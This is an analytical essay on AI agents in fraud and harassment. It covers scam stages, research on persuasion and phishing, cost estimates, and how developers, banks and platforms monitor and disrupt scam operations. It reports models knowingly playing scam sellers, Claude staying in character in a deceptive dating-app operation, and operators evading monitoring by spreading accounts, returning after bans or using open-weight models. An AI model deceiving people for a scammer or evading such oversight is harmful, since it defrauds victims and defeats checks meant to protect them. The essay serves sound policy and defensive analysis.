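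It is uncertain how well this holds for agents. BCG describes a swarm in which agents try different tactics and share what works, including which kinds of payment get past a bank's checks. If a swarm found one method that defeated the identity checks at many banks, all their customers would be exposed at once. Fraud would then be dangerous in the same way as hacking, where one software flaw can expose many victims at once. This is still a scenario, and the loss figures don't show that it has happened.

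It makes sense to add up separate harms when nobody will be able to stop them partway through. The word "collectively" therefore suits a model that resists shutdown, because once it is out of control, its later crimes are more or less inevitable. If banks or developers can close a scam operation, its later losses are still avoidable, and it would be odd to count them in advance against the decision to release the model. The relevant total is the extra loss per day multiplied by the number of days until someone can stop the harm.

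In the example of tenfold growth and a 20% share, the attributable loss is about $87 million a day. If developers, banks and platforms need 90 days to bring the losses under control, the total is about $8 billion, which is very serious but far below OpenAI's threshold. If they never bring them under control, the total passes $200 billion in a little over six years.

This rule gives OpenAI a principled reason to leave out fraud that others can stop quickly, but it applies to hacking too. Companies repair flaws, and developers close hackers' accounts as they do scammers'. To justify adding up the losses from hacking but not from fraud, OpenAI would have to show that defenders respond more slowly to automated hacking than to automated fraud, or that hacking carries a greater risk of a sudden extreme event. The second claim is quite plausible, but OpenAI argues for neither in its framework. The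 consistency argument therefore succeeds against anyone who says that small losses can never amount to a severe harm, but it does not establish that fraud has reached that level or soon will.

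## How much AI agents add to what fraudsters can already do

Fraud would have to grow many times over before one developer's share of it reached OpenAI's threshold. Whether AI agents could cause that growth depends on which parts of a scam they make cheaper or better, because the slowest part limits the rest. A long scam like the one that targeted the retired teacher has five stages: finding targets, making contact, building trust, extracting payment and moving the money.

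The most detailed account of how people do this work is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). It draws on interviews between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets, wrote to them and won their trust. The other 13% extracted payments, laundered money, ran the technology and managed everyone else. Most of the labour in these scams is therefore text conversation, which language models do well.

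### Advice and labour

A model can help a scammer by giving advice or by doing the work, and the most reassuring evidence is about advice. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of three kinds of fraud, Mai and colleagues gave 14 models sequences of 12 requests covering six stages, from planning to scaling up. They graded 20,088 answers on a six-point scale for how directly a criminal could use them. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and 5.6% of answers were rated ready to use or higher. On a second scale, 67.5% of answers offered nothing beyond what experts thought a basic web search would find.

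The 88.5% figure includes both refusals and answers from models that lacked the ability to help. Half of the requests openly stated a criminal purpose, so many of the low scores reflect refusals. Two models no longer refused after further training, and 22.5% of their answers were ready to use or better. But both were small, with roughly 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. The study did not test a large model without refusals, as OpenAI does for biology and hacking. The results show that ordinary models rarely gave criminals much practical advice, but not how much a frontier model could give.

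The study has other limits. Its requests were fixed in advance, so the simulated criminal could not adapt to the answers. Mai and colleagues did not measure uplift directly, because they relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of having people search. The newest models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. The AI Security Institute also notes that images, audio and video may help criminals to a different degree, which matters for a scam that depends on a fake video call from a finance director.

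Large scam operations probably never lacked advice. Scam compounds give their workers scripts, invented life stories and formal training, and people with no experience can start quickly. A model that wrote another script would add little, but an agent that used the script on a hundred people for six weeks would replace several workers. Testing the advice a model gives would not detect that ability.

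*FraudBench* (Wei et al., November 2026) comes closer because it examines models' own tendency to deceive. But its scenarios are single exchanges, and it scores the model's response instead of what happens to a victim, as Squire (2026) points out in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. Researchers have to let agents hold whole conversations to find out whether they can do a fraudster's work.

### Finding targets and making contact

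In the compounds, low-level workers send "wrong number" messages and approach people on dating sites. The workers ask about work, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems too poor or too sceptical. Each message takes very little effort, but a worker who contacts hundreds of people cannot research each one first.

Agents can do that research. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that gathered information about each target and sent a personalised email. 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The figure was 56% when a person helped the AI, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The study had only 101 participants across the four groups, so the difference between 54% and 56% is too small to distinguish from chance, but the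 gap between 12% and 54% is too large for chance to explain.

However, a click is only the start of a fraud, and click rates vary greatly with the recipients and the emails. In a later study by Heiding and Lermen, which Mai and colleagues describe, AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. The 54% figure is good evidence that automation can match an expert at this task, but a poor estimate of how many people AI would deceive in practice.

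Success with one target is also weak evidence of how many targets an operation can reach. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, measured both on a simulated social network with 10 fraudsters and 100 ordinary users, all played by AI models. The fraudsters could post publicly, message users privately and coordinate with one another, and the simulation covered 28 kinds of fraud.

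| Model playing the fraudsters | Private conversations that ended in fraud | Ordinary users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without private coordination | 35% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 in conversation but defrauded fewer than half as many users. The DeepSeek-R1 agents were far more active in public and often commented on one another's posts, which kept the posts visible. Several would also approach the same user in private. A test of single conversations, such as the one Meta used, would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for total harm.

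Total harm may depend more on the supply of fraudulent accounts than on the supply of targets. In the simulation, ten fraudsters run by another model, DeepSeek-V3, defrauded about 12 users out of 100, 15 out of 200 and 7 out of 500. A larger population gave them no lasting gain, probably because ten accounts could approach only so many people. Ren and colleagues had restricted the fraudsters to the activity level of normal users. When they used 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users, the number of victims rose from 18 to 165, almost in proportion to the number of fraudulent accounts.

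The DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters deceived 11% of users when one model played the users and 1% when a stronger model did, so the simulation's rates are not reliable estimates for real people. The agents also could not use tools outside the network, so the simulation did not test whether they could open accounts or get past identity checks.

There is very little evidence on whether real strangers would answer an agent's first message. Most of the other experiments start with someone who has already agreed to talk. This gap is serious because many real targets ignore the first message or stop replying within a day.

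### Building trust

Winning trust takes weeks or months of daily messages, and agents could save the most labour at this stage. Gressel and colleagues tested this stage with 22 participants who did not know they were talking to an AI. For seven days, each participant exchanged text messages with two partners, one human and one an agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. At the end, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

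The agent persuaded 46% of the participants (about ten people), while the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the agent and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The agent could forget a participant's name, make an excuse and continue the conversation. Some participants became suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them ended up believing that their partner was human.

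These results probably exaggerate the agent's advantage over a real scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas workers in a scam compound may have months of practice. The agent and the humans recommended different kinds of app, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers also told participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so nobody could stop answering. Installing an app is also much less risky than investing savings. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that an agent could pass as a person for a week and win at least as much trust as a briefly trained amateur. The models tested are now old, so today's agents can probably do better.

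Longer conversations seem to help the fraudster. In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 11% of conversations limited to five rounds and 60% of those limited to 40. If people respond the same way, agents' ability to keep talking to targets whom a human worker would have dropped matters a great deal.

The best evidence on persuasion suggests that agents may not be much better than skilled people at this stage, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for political positions in text conversations, and the models changed participants' views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including former world champions. The models' advantage seems to have come from giving more information. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54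 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

An agent posing as a lonely engineer has to accept the same restriction, because many targets would realise what it was if it answered every message at once with 300 words. Gressel and colleagues therefore made their agent write short messages and wait before replying. So AI's advantage in political argument probably does not carry over to romance scams. But even the restricted model matched coached debaters, and a scam compound could never hire enough people with that skill to talk to every target. Agents could therefore improve the average conversation without being better than the best human scammer.

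Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were bad at noticing false claims. Whether people thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. Political claims differ from a false life story, but the result gives little reason to expect that targets will spot a scammer's lies.

Estimates of the cost of using agents at this stage conflict. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to commercial models. *Cheap Date?*, however, estimated that moderately sized open models would cut the cost of a romance scam by over 90%. Both could be right, since an open model can be much cheaper to run than a commercial one, and a trafficked worker costs a criminal much less than an employee would. Cost also depends on the length of the scam. Xing, Wang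 and Yu (2026) explain in *Your Token Is Gone* that long conversations and teams of agents use more computing power, so the cost of a three-message exchange is a poor guide to the cost of a six-week relationship.

### Extracting payment

In every compound that the insiders described, workers handed the target over to a senior specialist before anyone asked for large sums. The specialist brings the target onto the fake trading site and later invents fees when the target tries to withdraw money. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A clumsy request could waste weeks of work, so managers are unlikely to make this the first stage they give to an agent.

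Agents have for some time been able to handle the simpler payments that researchers have studied. In 2024, Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish, and in 2025 Badhe's *ScamAgents* showed that an agent could conduct entire scam calls. Ordinary commercial models will now do similar work in text at almost no cost.

Squire tested ten models in November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, on a scam common in second-hand marketplaces. The seller offers free furniture, asks for a $35 or $70 delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, against buyers who ranged from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

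As the seller, Kimi K3 obtained payment in 99 of its 120 conversations, while Grok 4.7 refused all 120. Three kinds of buyer paid in about nine out of ten conversations in which the seller took part. Guarded buyers, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid in only 21%, and the most willing sellers got some of them to pay by inventing an identity. In 133 conversations, the seller wrote in its reasoning or messages that the arrangement might be a scam but took the money anyway.

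The 61% figure is almost no evidence of how many people would pay. The buyers were AI models instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. The same model also played both sides of each conversation, so a high score could reflect a skilful seller or a gullible buyer. The study is much stronger evidence that models will play the seller. Eight of the ten did so in almost every conversation, without any special effort to defeat their safeguards.

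It also shows a problem with using refusals to measure safety. Claude Opus 5.5 refused outright in only three conversations, but in 88 it let the buyer pay on delivery, which removed the buyer's risk. Counting only refusals would have made it look about as dangerous as models that took the money nearly every time. For fraud by agents, whether the victim loses money is more informative than how often the model complies.

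The clearest evidence that AI can get people to hand over real money comes from charity fundraising. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers collecting for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, an increase more than three times as large.

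This is still very different from a scam. The charity was real and well known, and the participants were giving away a small sum they had just earned. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A criminal who wants repeated deposits, rather than a single delivery fee, would therefore have to keep the conversation going, as the compounds already do.

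### Moving the money

None of these studies tested whether an agent can launder money. Squire left out payment accounts and transfers, and Ren and colleagues confined their fraudsters to the social network. Insiders said that laundering and maintaining fake trading sites were too important to risk automating. The evidence is therefore weakest on one of the two abilities that Meta's framework emphasises.

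People already launder very large sums without agents. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, or nearly $19 billion a year. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) reports that a 97-country operation against social engineering scams intercepted $293 million, which is less than 2% of that yearly average. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different crimes and police and banks also recover money in other ways. But it suggests that laundering costs large syndicates money and time more than it sets a fixed limit on what they can steal.

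### What criminals use AI for now

Scam operations use AI widely, but mostly to assist human workers. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues questioned 34 insiders, all of whom reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish messages, draft replies from the chat history, and translate messages into fluent Arabic, Portuguese, Italian and other languages. Some operations had begun small trials in which one worker used AI to answer several targets at once.

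None of the insiders described an operation in which AI did all the trust-building, let alone the whole scam. But that was in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the interviews cannot rule out fully automated operations today. They do show that syndicates with their own AI specialists used AI in their daily work and still kept their human workers.

Official figures are weaker evidence of how much AI agents add to fraud than the headlines suggest. In its assessment of cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL (2026) linked AI to more than half of cases.

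*AI Now Drives 55% of Cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL Finds* (Diarra, 2026) puts AI's share of reported cases at 55% and losses at $484 million, double the earlier figure. *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) also attributes the increase to AI.

However, "linked to" is a much weaker claim than "drives". A scammer who uses a chatbot to correct a message has committed a crime linked to AI, but might have committed it without the chatbot. The African figure also covers all cybercrime, not just fraud. The FBI's far lower figure, about 4% of reported American losses, measures something different. Neither figure is an estimate of how much crime AI added or how much of it agents ran.

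INTERPOL's head of information security, Bjørn Watne, told CNBC that AI mainly adds speed and scale to existing techniques, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น* (October 2026). Scammers can pursue several victims at once, and better translation and false identities make them harder to recognise. INTERPOL (2026) has also launched a campaign to warn the public that scammers use AI to mimic friends, colleagues and relatives. All of this fits what the insiders described, but greater speed and scale could still satisfy OpenAI's net new criterion.

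### Whether conversation is the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that talking to victims was never what limited fraud. Criminals also need accounts that platforms don't close and ways to launder money, and the largest syndicates already have very cheap labour. Squire cites a United Nations estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams. The analysis that Meta commissioned similarly found that AI could help fraudsters more with tasks other than talking to victims.

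The cost of accounts supports this argument. In Squire's test, the seller's side of the conversation cost less than half a cent per payment with the four cheapest models. Suppose a human worker costs $2 an hour and spends ten minutes on each conversation, and each account costs $70 and lasts for 100 conversations. Insiders reported $70 as the lower end of the price range for a profile with a purchased identity.

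| Cost per conversation | Human worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Labour or computing | $0.33 | $0.005 |
| Account | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Total | $1.03 | $0.71 |
| Share of targets who must pay $35 to cover the total | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The agent cuts the cost of talking to targets by over 98% but the total cost by only about a third. To break even, the scam needs one target in 50 to pay, but it would need only one in 7,000 if accounts were free. Platforms that close fraudulent accounts sooner could therefore cancel much of what criminals save on labour. An agent that could create and maintain accounts cheaply would help fraudsters far more than one that only wrote better messages.

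The work that agents do not yet do also limits how much fraud can grow. If agents took over the work of 87% of the staff in the Myanmar division, and all 300 people moved to the remaining 13% of the work, the division could handle at most about 7.7 times as many victims. Even that assumes newly trained workers could extract payments and launder money as well as the specialists. If a developer were responsible for a fifth of the increase in American losses, those losses would have to grow about ninefold for its share to pass $200 billion, even after adjusting for underreporting. Automating conversation alone would probably not produce that much growth, unless syndicates also hired many more specialists or agents learned to do the specialists' work.

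The limit is only a rough guide because it comes from one division running one kind of scam. Marketplace scams need no specialist to extract a payment, and they could grow much more before reaching a similar limit. They also take far less from each victim.

Even where human labour is cheap, agents can offer scam syndicates an advantage because agents don't need a compound. A compound requires buildings, guards, food and protection from local authorities, and police can raid it. Gressel and colleagues expect pressure on the compounds to push syndicates towards automation even if trafficked workers remain cheaper per message. That shift might reduce forced labour but make the scams harder to shut down.

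The objection also applies only to criminals who control such labour, and agents probably add the most for someone who does not. According to the insiders, a copy of a fake trading site costs a little over $200, and a purchased identity less than half of that. A lone scammer could already afford both, but not hundreds of workers to write to targets every day for six weeks. If agents can do that work, one person could attempt a kind of fraud that used to require an organisation. That is a better reason to call agent-run fraud net new than any saving to an existing syndicate. The lone scammer would still need accounts that survive for six weeks and someone to launder the proceeds, so the size of the threat depends heavily on how quickly platforms, banks and developers can find and close the operation.

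## Whether mass abuse can be detected and stopped in time

Supporters of a narrow framework expect large frauds to be easy to notice. An operator whose agents deceive 300,000 people leaves far more traces than one who deceives three, so developers and banks should be able to find and close the operation even if nobody tested the model for fraud before release. This requires the developer to spot the abuse among ordinary use, someone to connect the victims' losses to a particular model and account, and someone to shut the operation down before the losses mount. The evidence that developers find some large operations is fairly good, but there is much less evidence on how soon they do.

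### Why volume helps only if someone can link the conversations

An operator who runs a thousand romance scams will usually reuse a life story, a fake trading site or a payment method, and each new victim might complain. A single message reveals much less. A question about a grandson's exam is ordinary, and *Why AI-powered cyber fraud is winning* (Kaganovich and Stone, 2026) warns that people can no longer rely on signs such as broken grammar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in users' behavior over time instead of judging isolated exchanges.

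Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are scams. Its detector catches 95% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Scams | Honest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 99,990 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,899,010 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged conversations is a scam. The developer would need about 1,050 people working eight hours a day to review them all at five minutes each. Blocking them all automatically would interrupt nearly 100,000 honest conversations a day.

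Some of those honest users would be the people the detector is meant to protect. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. Someone checking a suspicious message and a scammer polishing the same message give the model nearly the same text. At three to one, a detector that recognised scam messages perfectly would still flag three people seeking help for every scammer.

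High-volume abuse is easier to detect when the developer can tell which conversations belong together. Suppose a much worse detector flags only 5% of scams and still flags 1% of honest conversations. Applied to conversations one at a time, it would flag 50 scams and almost 100,000 honest conversations a day. But if the developer can group conversations by customer, and each customer has 1,000 of them, an honest customer would average 10 flags and a scammer 50. If the developer investigated every customer with at least 30 flags, it would catch more than 99% of these scammers and investigate fewer than one honest customer in a million.

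That is too optimistic, because it assumes the detector's mistakes are independent. A company that runs an honest companion app or trains bank staff to recognise fraud might trigger the detector in many of its conversations. And if the scammer's 1,000 conversations come from 1,000 apparently unrelated accounts, the developer has to judge each one separately. Linking accounts therefore matters more than making the detector somewhat better at reading messages.

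### Monitoring a user's behaviour as a whole

Testing a feature before release can improve the monitoring that follows. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Before the launch, Anthropic found in tests that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam, and it built new detection methods in response.

A click gives a monitor even less information than a message does. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A detector that scores each click separately cannot distinguish between the two.

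A monitoring method that Anthropic published in February 2025 summarizes interactions in two steps. A language model first condenses each interaction, however long, into a short summary of what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes an overview of the pattern. It rates how harmful the pattern seems and cites the interactions that support its rating. A human reviewer reads the overview, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

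Anthropic's staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of abusive users the system caught. Sumers and colleagues also checked the system's harm ratings against reviewers' decisions, but they don't report the error rates. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst abuse it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so by early 2025 it had not faced much organised fraud.

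The method suits agent-run fraud because a hundred friendly conversations that all lead to the same trading site look very strange when summarized together. It works less well when the operator spreads those conversations over many accounts, since it usually examines one user at a time. Another Anthropic system, Clio, looks for patterns across many users, though in less depth.

Agents may also make monitoring harder. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns that methods designed around actions people initiate may prove insufficient when agents run long tasks through several sub-agents. The Forum expects developers to need new ways to follow agents' behaviour without compromising users' privacy. Monitoring and privacy conflict sharply in the case of romance scams, because finding them in a developer's records requires reading very personal conversations.

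### What developers have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of AI doing most of the talking. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or nearly two every second. Users paid to keep chatting. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to take video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

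Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charges were visible from inside any exchange, despite the operation's size. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character.

The crucial evidence was the apps' advertising, which promised real people. A review of all the studio's traffic would have shown thousands of personas instructed never to admit that they were automated. That would have been a good reason to investigate, but an investigator would still have had to look at the apps themselves to establish the fraud.

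OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a smaller and only partly automated operation, which the company named "Date Bait". Scammers, very probably in Cambodia, placed social media advertisements aimed at young men in Indonesia. When men responded, a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human workers and automated messages pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

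Most of the evidence came from the scammers, who also used ChatGPT to run their business. They had it analyse their accounts and write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount to aim for in a final payment. Their inputs suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Using one assistant for so much of the work probably made the operation more efficient, but it also gave investigators an unusually full record.

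Sometimes the first sign of abuse comes from outside the developer. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. The network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and may have dealt with hundreds of targets. High volume also makes it more likely that a scam will reach an investigator by accident. In a 2025 case, scammers sending bulk text messages to American numbers reached one of OpenAI's own investigators, who could then follow the scam from the victim's side.

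Google's main case is larger, but less of the conversation was automated. In June 2026 Google sued a network called the Outsider Enterprise, whose members allegedly used Gemini to write code for fake websites, according to The Next Web's *Google sues Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini to build phishing sites*. The network rented its tools to other criminals for as little as $88 a week. The security vendor Paubox reports that Google linked the service to 9,000 fake websites between November 2025 and April 2026, and to 2.5 million messages in the two weeks to 1 June.

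Developers can clearly find some large operations. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks of all kinds. But developers' reports cover only the operations they caught, so the share they missed is unknown.

The more serious gap is in how long the operations ran. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the total running time of the dating apps, Date Bait or the Poipet network. Google's dates for Outsider imply at least six months. There are also no public, verified loss figures for the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, so outsiders cannot estimate how much money each operation took before the company acted.

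### Connecting a loss to a model

Suppose the retired teacher goes to the police with a name, a phone number, the address of the trading site and weeks of messages. None of this identifies the model that wrote the messages. The police would have to ask one developer after another to search its records, and a developer could help only if it had kept them.

Several models may also have contributed to the abuse. In the dating app case, Claude held the automated conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. Each company could see only its own part, so Anthropic gave the others the relevant details. Such sharing has worked before, when Anthropic published enough detail about a propaganda operation for OpenAI to connect it to one that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

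Banning an account can disrupt an operation more when agents run it than when criminals use AI only to prepare their material. Once Gemini has written the code for a fake website, the site can keep working after Google closes the account that requested it. An operation whose agents write the messages needs the model for every reply, so a ban can interrupt thousands of conversations at once. The disruption lasts only until the operator connects another model. Anthropic does not say whether the dating apps did so.

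Xing and colleagues point out that a provider's safeguards have little effect on an open-weight model that criminals run themselves. Anthropic faced the same limit after a consultant used Claude to help build a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service, because the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the design, but the system kept running.

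It is hard to tell how much fraud already runs on models of this kind, since developers' reports mostly cover people who used their own services. Some criminals still depend on commercial models. Google investigated Xanthorox, which its sellers claimed was a private AI built for crime, and found that it ran on commercial and open-source products, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. The dating app studio and the Date Bait scammers also used hosted models, although free ones were available. That preference may not last, because moderately sized open models already seem good enough for much of the conversation in a romance scam. Developers' monitoring is therefore probably more useful against fraud now than it will be in a few years.

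### What banks, platforms and telecoms firms can see

Other companies can still detect a scam from their own evidence. A bank, for example, can see that a customer who has never bought cryptocurrency is sending most of their savings to a new account.

Platforms and phone companies already block scams in very large numbers. *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an article reporting that Google worked with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to block many of Outsider's texts, and that scam detection in Google's messaging app stops about 10 billion texts a month. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports that the company removed over 134 million scam advertisements in 2025 and acted against nearly 12 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year.

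Meta estimates that 300,000 people work in scam compounds, so 12 million accounts in six months is about 40 per worker. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that platforms can find very large numbers of fraudulent accounts without putting the scam centres out of business. Meta also found that users' reports of scam advertisements fell by more than half over 15 months. There may have been fewer scams, or fewer people may have reported them.

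A scam often passes through several companies, and each has only part of the evidence. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes criminals who register large numbers of Google accounts with official-sounding addresses. They typically approach victims on another company's messaging app, send a meeting invitation from one of the accounts, and pose as police officers on the call. Google can see the accounts, the messaging company can see the first contact, and only the bank can see the payment.

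Meta has removed tens of thousands of accounts, profiles and pages through a programme in which more than 50 financial institutions share information about scams. That is far fewer than 12 million, but each removal may prevent more harm than usual, because an account that a bank reports may well have already taken someone's money.

Someone who can see only the conversation may also have a defence. Xing and colleagues built TokenTrap, a system that answers a suspected scam agent with harmless requests that take a lot of computation, such as a difficult mathematical task that the agent has to keep revising. In 50-round tests, these requests increased the amount of text the agents processed by between 568 and 2,487 times. That could make agent-run scams less profitable, even on a downloaded model. But someone has to recognise the scam before using TokenTrap, and banks and platforms face the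 same problem.

### Why late reports matter more than missing ones

Most victims never report a scam, but this hinders detection less than it distorts the loss figures, because investigators don't need every victim to come forward. If only 14% report, as in the American survey behind one estimate of total losses, an operation with 20,000 victims still produces 2,800 complaints. According to Paubox, Android users flagged 55,000 of Outsider's texts in the same two weeks that it sent 2.5 million messages. That is only about one in 45, and many recipients would have had other phones, but 55,000 reports are more than enough to show that something is wrong.

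Delay is a bigger problem, especially in a long scam. The teacher has no reason to complain during six weeks of friendly conversation, or while the balance on the fake trading site is rising. Suppose agents start 20,000 such conversations a day, 1% of the targets eventually pay $5,000 each after six weeks, and complaints lead investigators to the operation on day 60. By then the agents have started 1.2 million conversations. Only the targets from the first 18 days have had time to pay, so 3,600 people have lost a total of $18 million.

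The same delay also gives investigators time to prevent losses. On day 60, another 8,400 future victims are still in conversation and have paid nothing. If investigators close the operation that day and the operator cannot resume the conversations, they prevent 70% of the losses that the conversations already under way would have caused. Monitoring by the developer has an advantage over complaints for slow scams, because a developer that noticed the pattern in the first six weeks could prevent all of those losses.

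In an impersonation scam, an accounts employee fooled by a fake finance director may pay within the hour. Only a check already in place, such as calling the director back on a known number, is likely to stop the payment. Even if the company discovers the fraud the same day and warns others, an operator using agents to call thousands of companies at once could finish before the warning reaches them.

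Legal action can shut down an operation quickly once it begins, but it can still come after large-scale harm. Google obtained a court order against Lighthouse, an earlier phishing service, and said that this effectively shut the service down within hours of the complaint, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*. By then, Lighthouse had allegedly compromised between 15 million and 100 million credit cards in the United States alone.

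OpenAI finds that scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to restart with some changes. If a developer takes 30 days to find an operation and the operator takes three days to return after each ban, the operation is active 91% of the time. If the developer finds it in three days, that falls to 50%. A count of banned accounts would not show this difference, which is another reason for developers to publish how long each operation ran.

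### The comparison with a biological attack

Monitoring can also catch dangerous biological work early. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affected how well it spread and evaded immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help with vaccines. Like scammers who return after a ban, the platform's operator regained access within days.

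Biological misuse is in one respect easier to monitor than fraud. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Specialists can examine 35 projects individually, even if the purpose of some remains unclear, but nobody could review millions of friendly conversations that way to find fraud.

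Fraud and biological weapons differ most in what happens when monitoring fails. Banks, platforms and the police may still stop a scam operation that the developer misses, but if the developer misses a weapons project, the next visible event may be the outbreak. Even then, people may not realise that someone caused it. Anthropic notes, for example, that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be difficult to distinguish from a natural outbreak. This is a strong reason to rely on monitoring more for fraud than for biological weapons, at least while the model runs on the developer's servers.

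## Harassment and impersonation whose harm is not financial

Banks and police can often limit the damage from a scam that an AI developer misses, because the criminal still has to collect and move the money. Harassment involves no payment that they could block. If the local journalist in the earlier example gives up her work, the harm is serious and perhaps permanent, but most frontier frameworks have no good way to count it.

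### Why deaths and dollars miss the harm

Suppose coordinated abuse drove all 20,000 journalists in a country out of their jobs, and each lost $50,000 in pay. The financial loss would be $1 billion, or 0.5% of OpenAI's threshold if we take that threshold to be $200 billion. A threshold in dollars would cover only the lost pay and leave out the harm to the country of losing its press.

OpenAI's other measure of severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Persistent abuse can cause severe mental illness, so a large enough harassment campaign might qualify if such illness counts as grave injury. But someone would have to diagnose the victims and show that the abuse caused their illness. This kind of harm fits more easily under the EU's Code of Practice, whose reporting duty covers mental health.

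Harassment fits OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable better than fraud does. Nobody can reliably withdraw a sexual image once strangers have saved copies of it, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who read the original accusation. Severity is therefore the main obstacle to including harassment, and whether harassment qualifies depends heavily on the choice to measure severity in deaths and dollars.

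### What agents change

A man with a grudge against a journalist might need two minutes to write each message, so 300 messages would take him ten hours. An agent could write them in minutes, send them from accounts with different names and styles, and continue for months after he would have lost interest. Adding her editor and her sister as targets would take almost no extra effort.

Agents can also research the target instead of repeating the same insults, as cruder abuse does. An agent could read ten years of the journalist's articles, find one that needed a correction, and build an accusation of dishonesty around it. The true detail makes the false accusation more believable. A polite letter to her employer about that article might not break any platform's rules.

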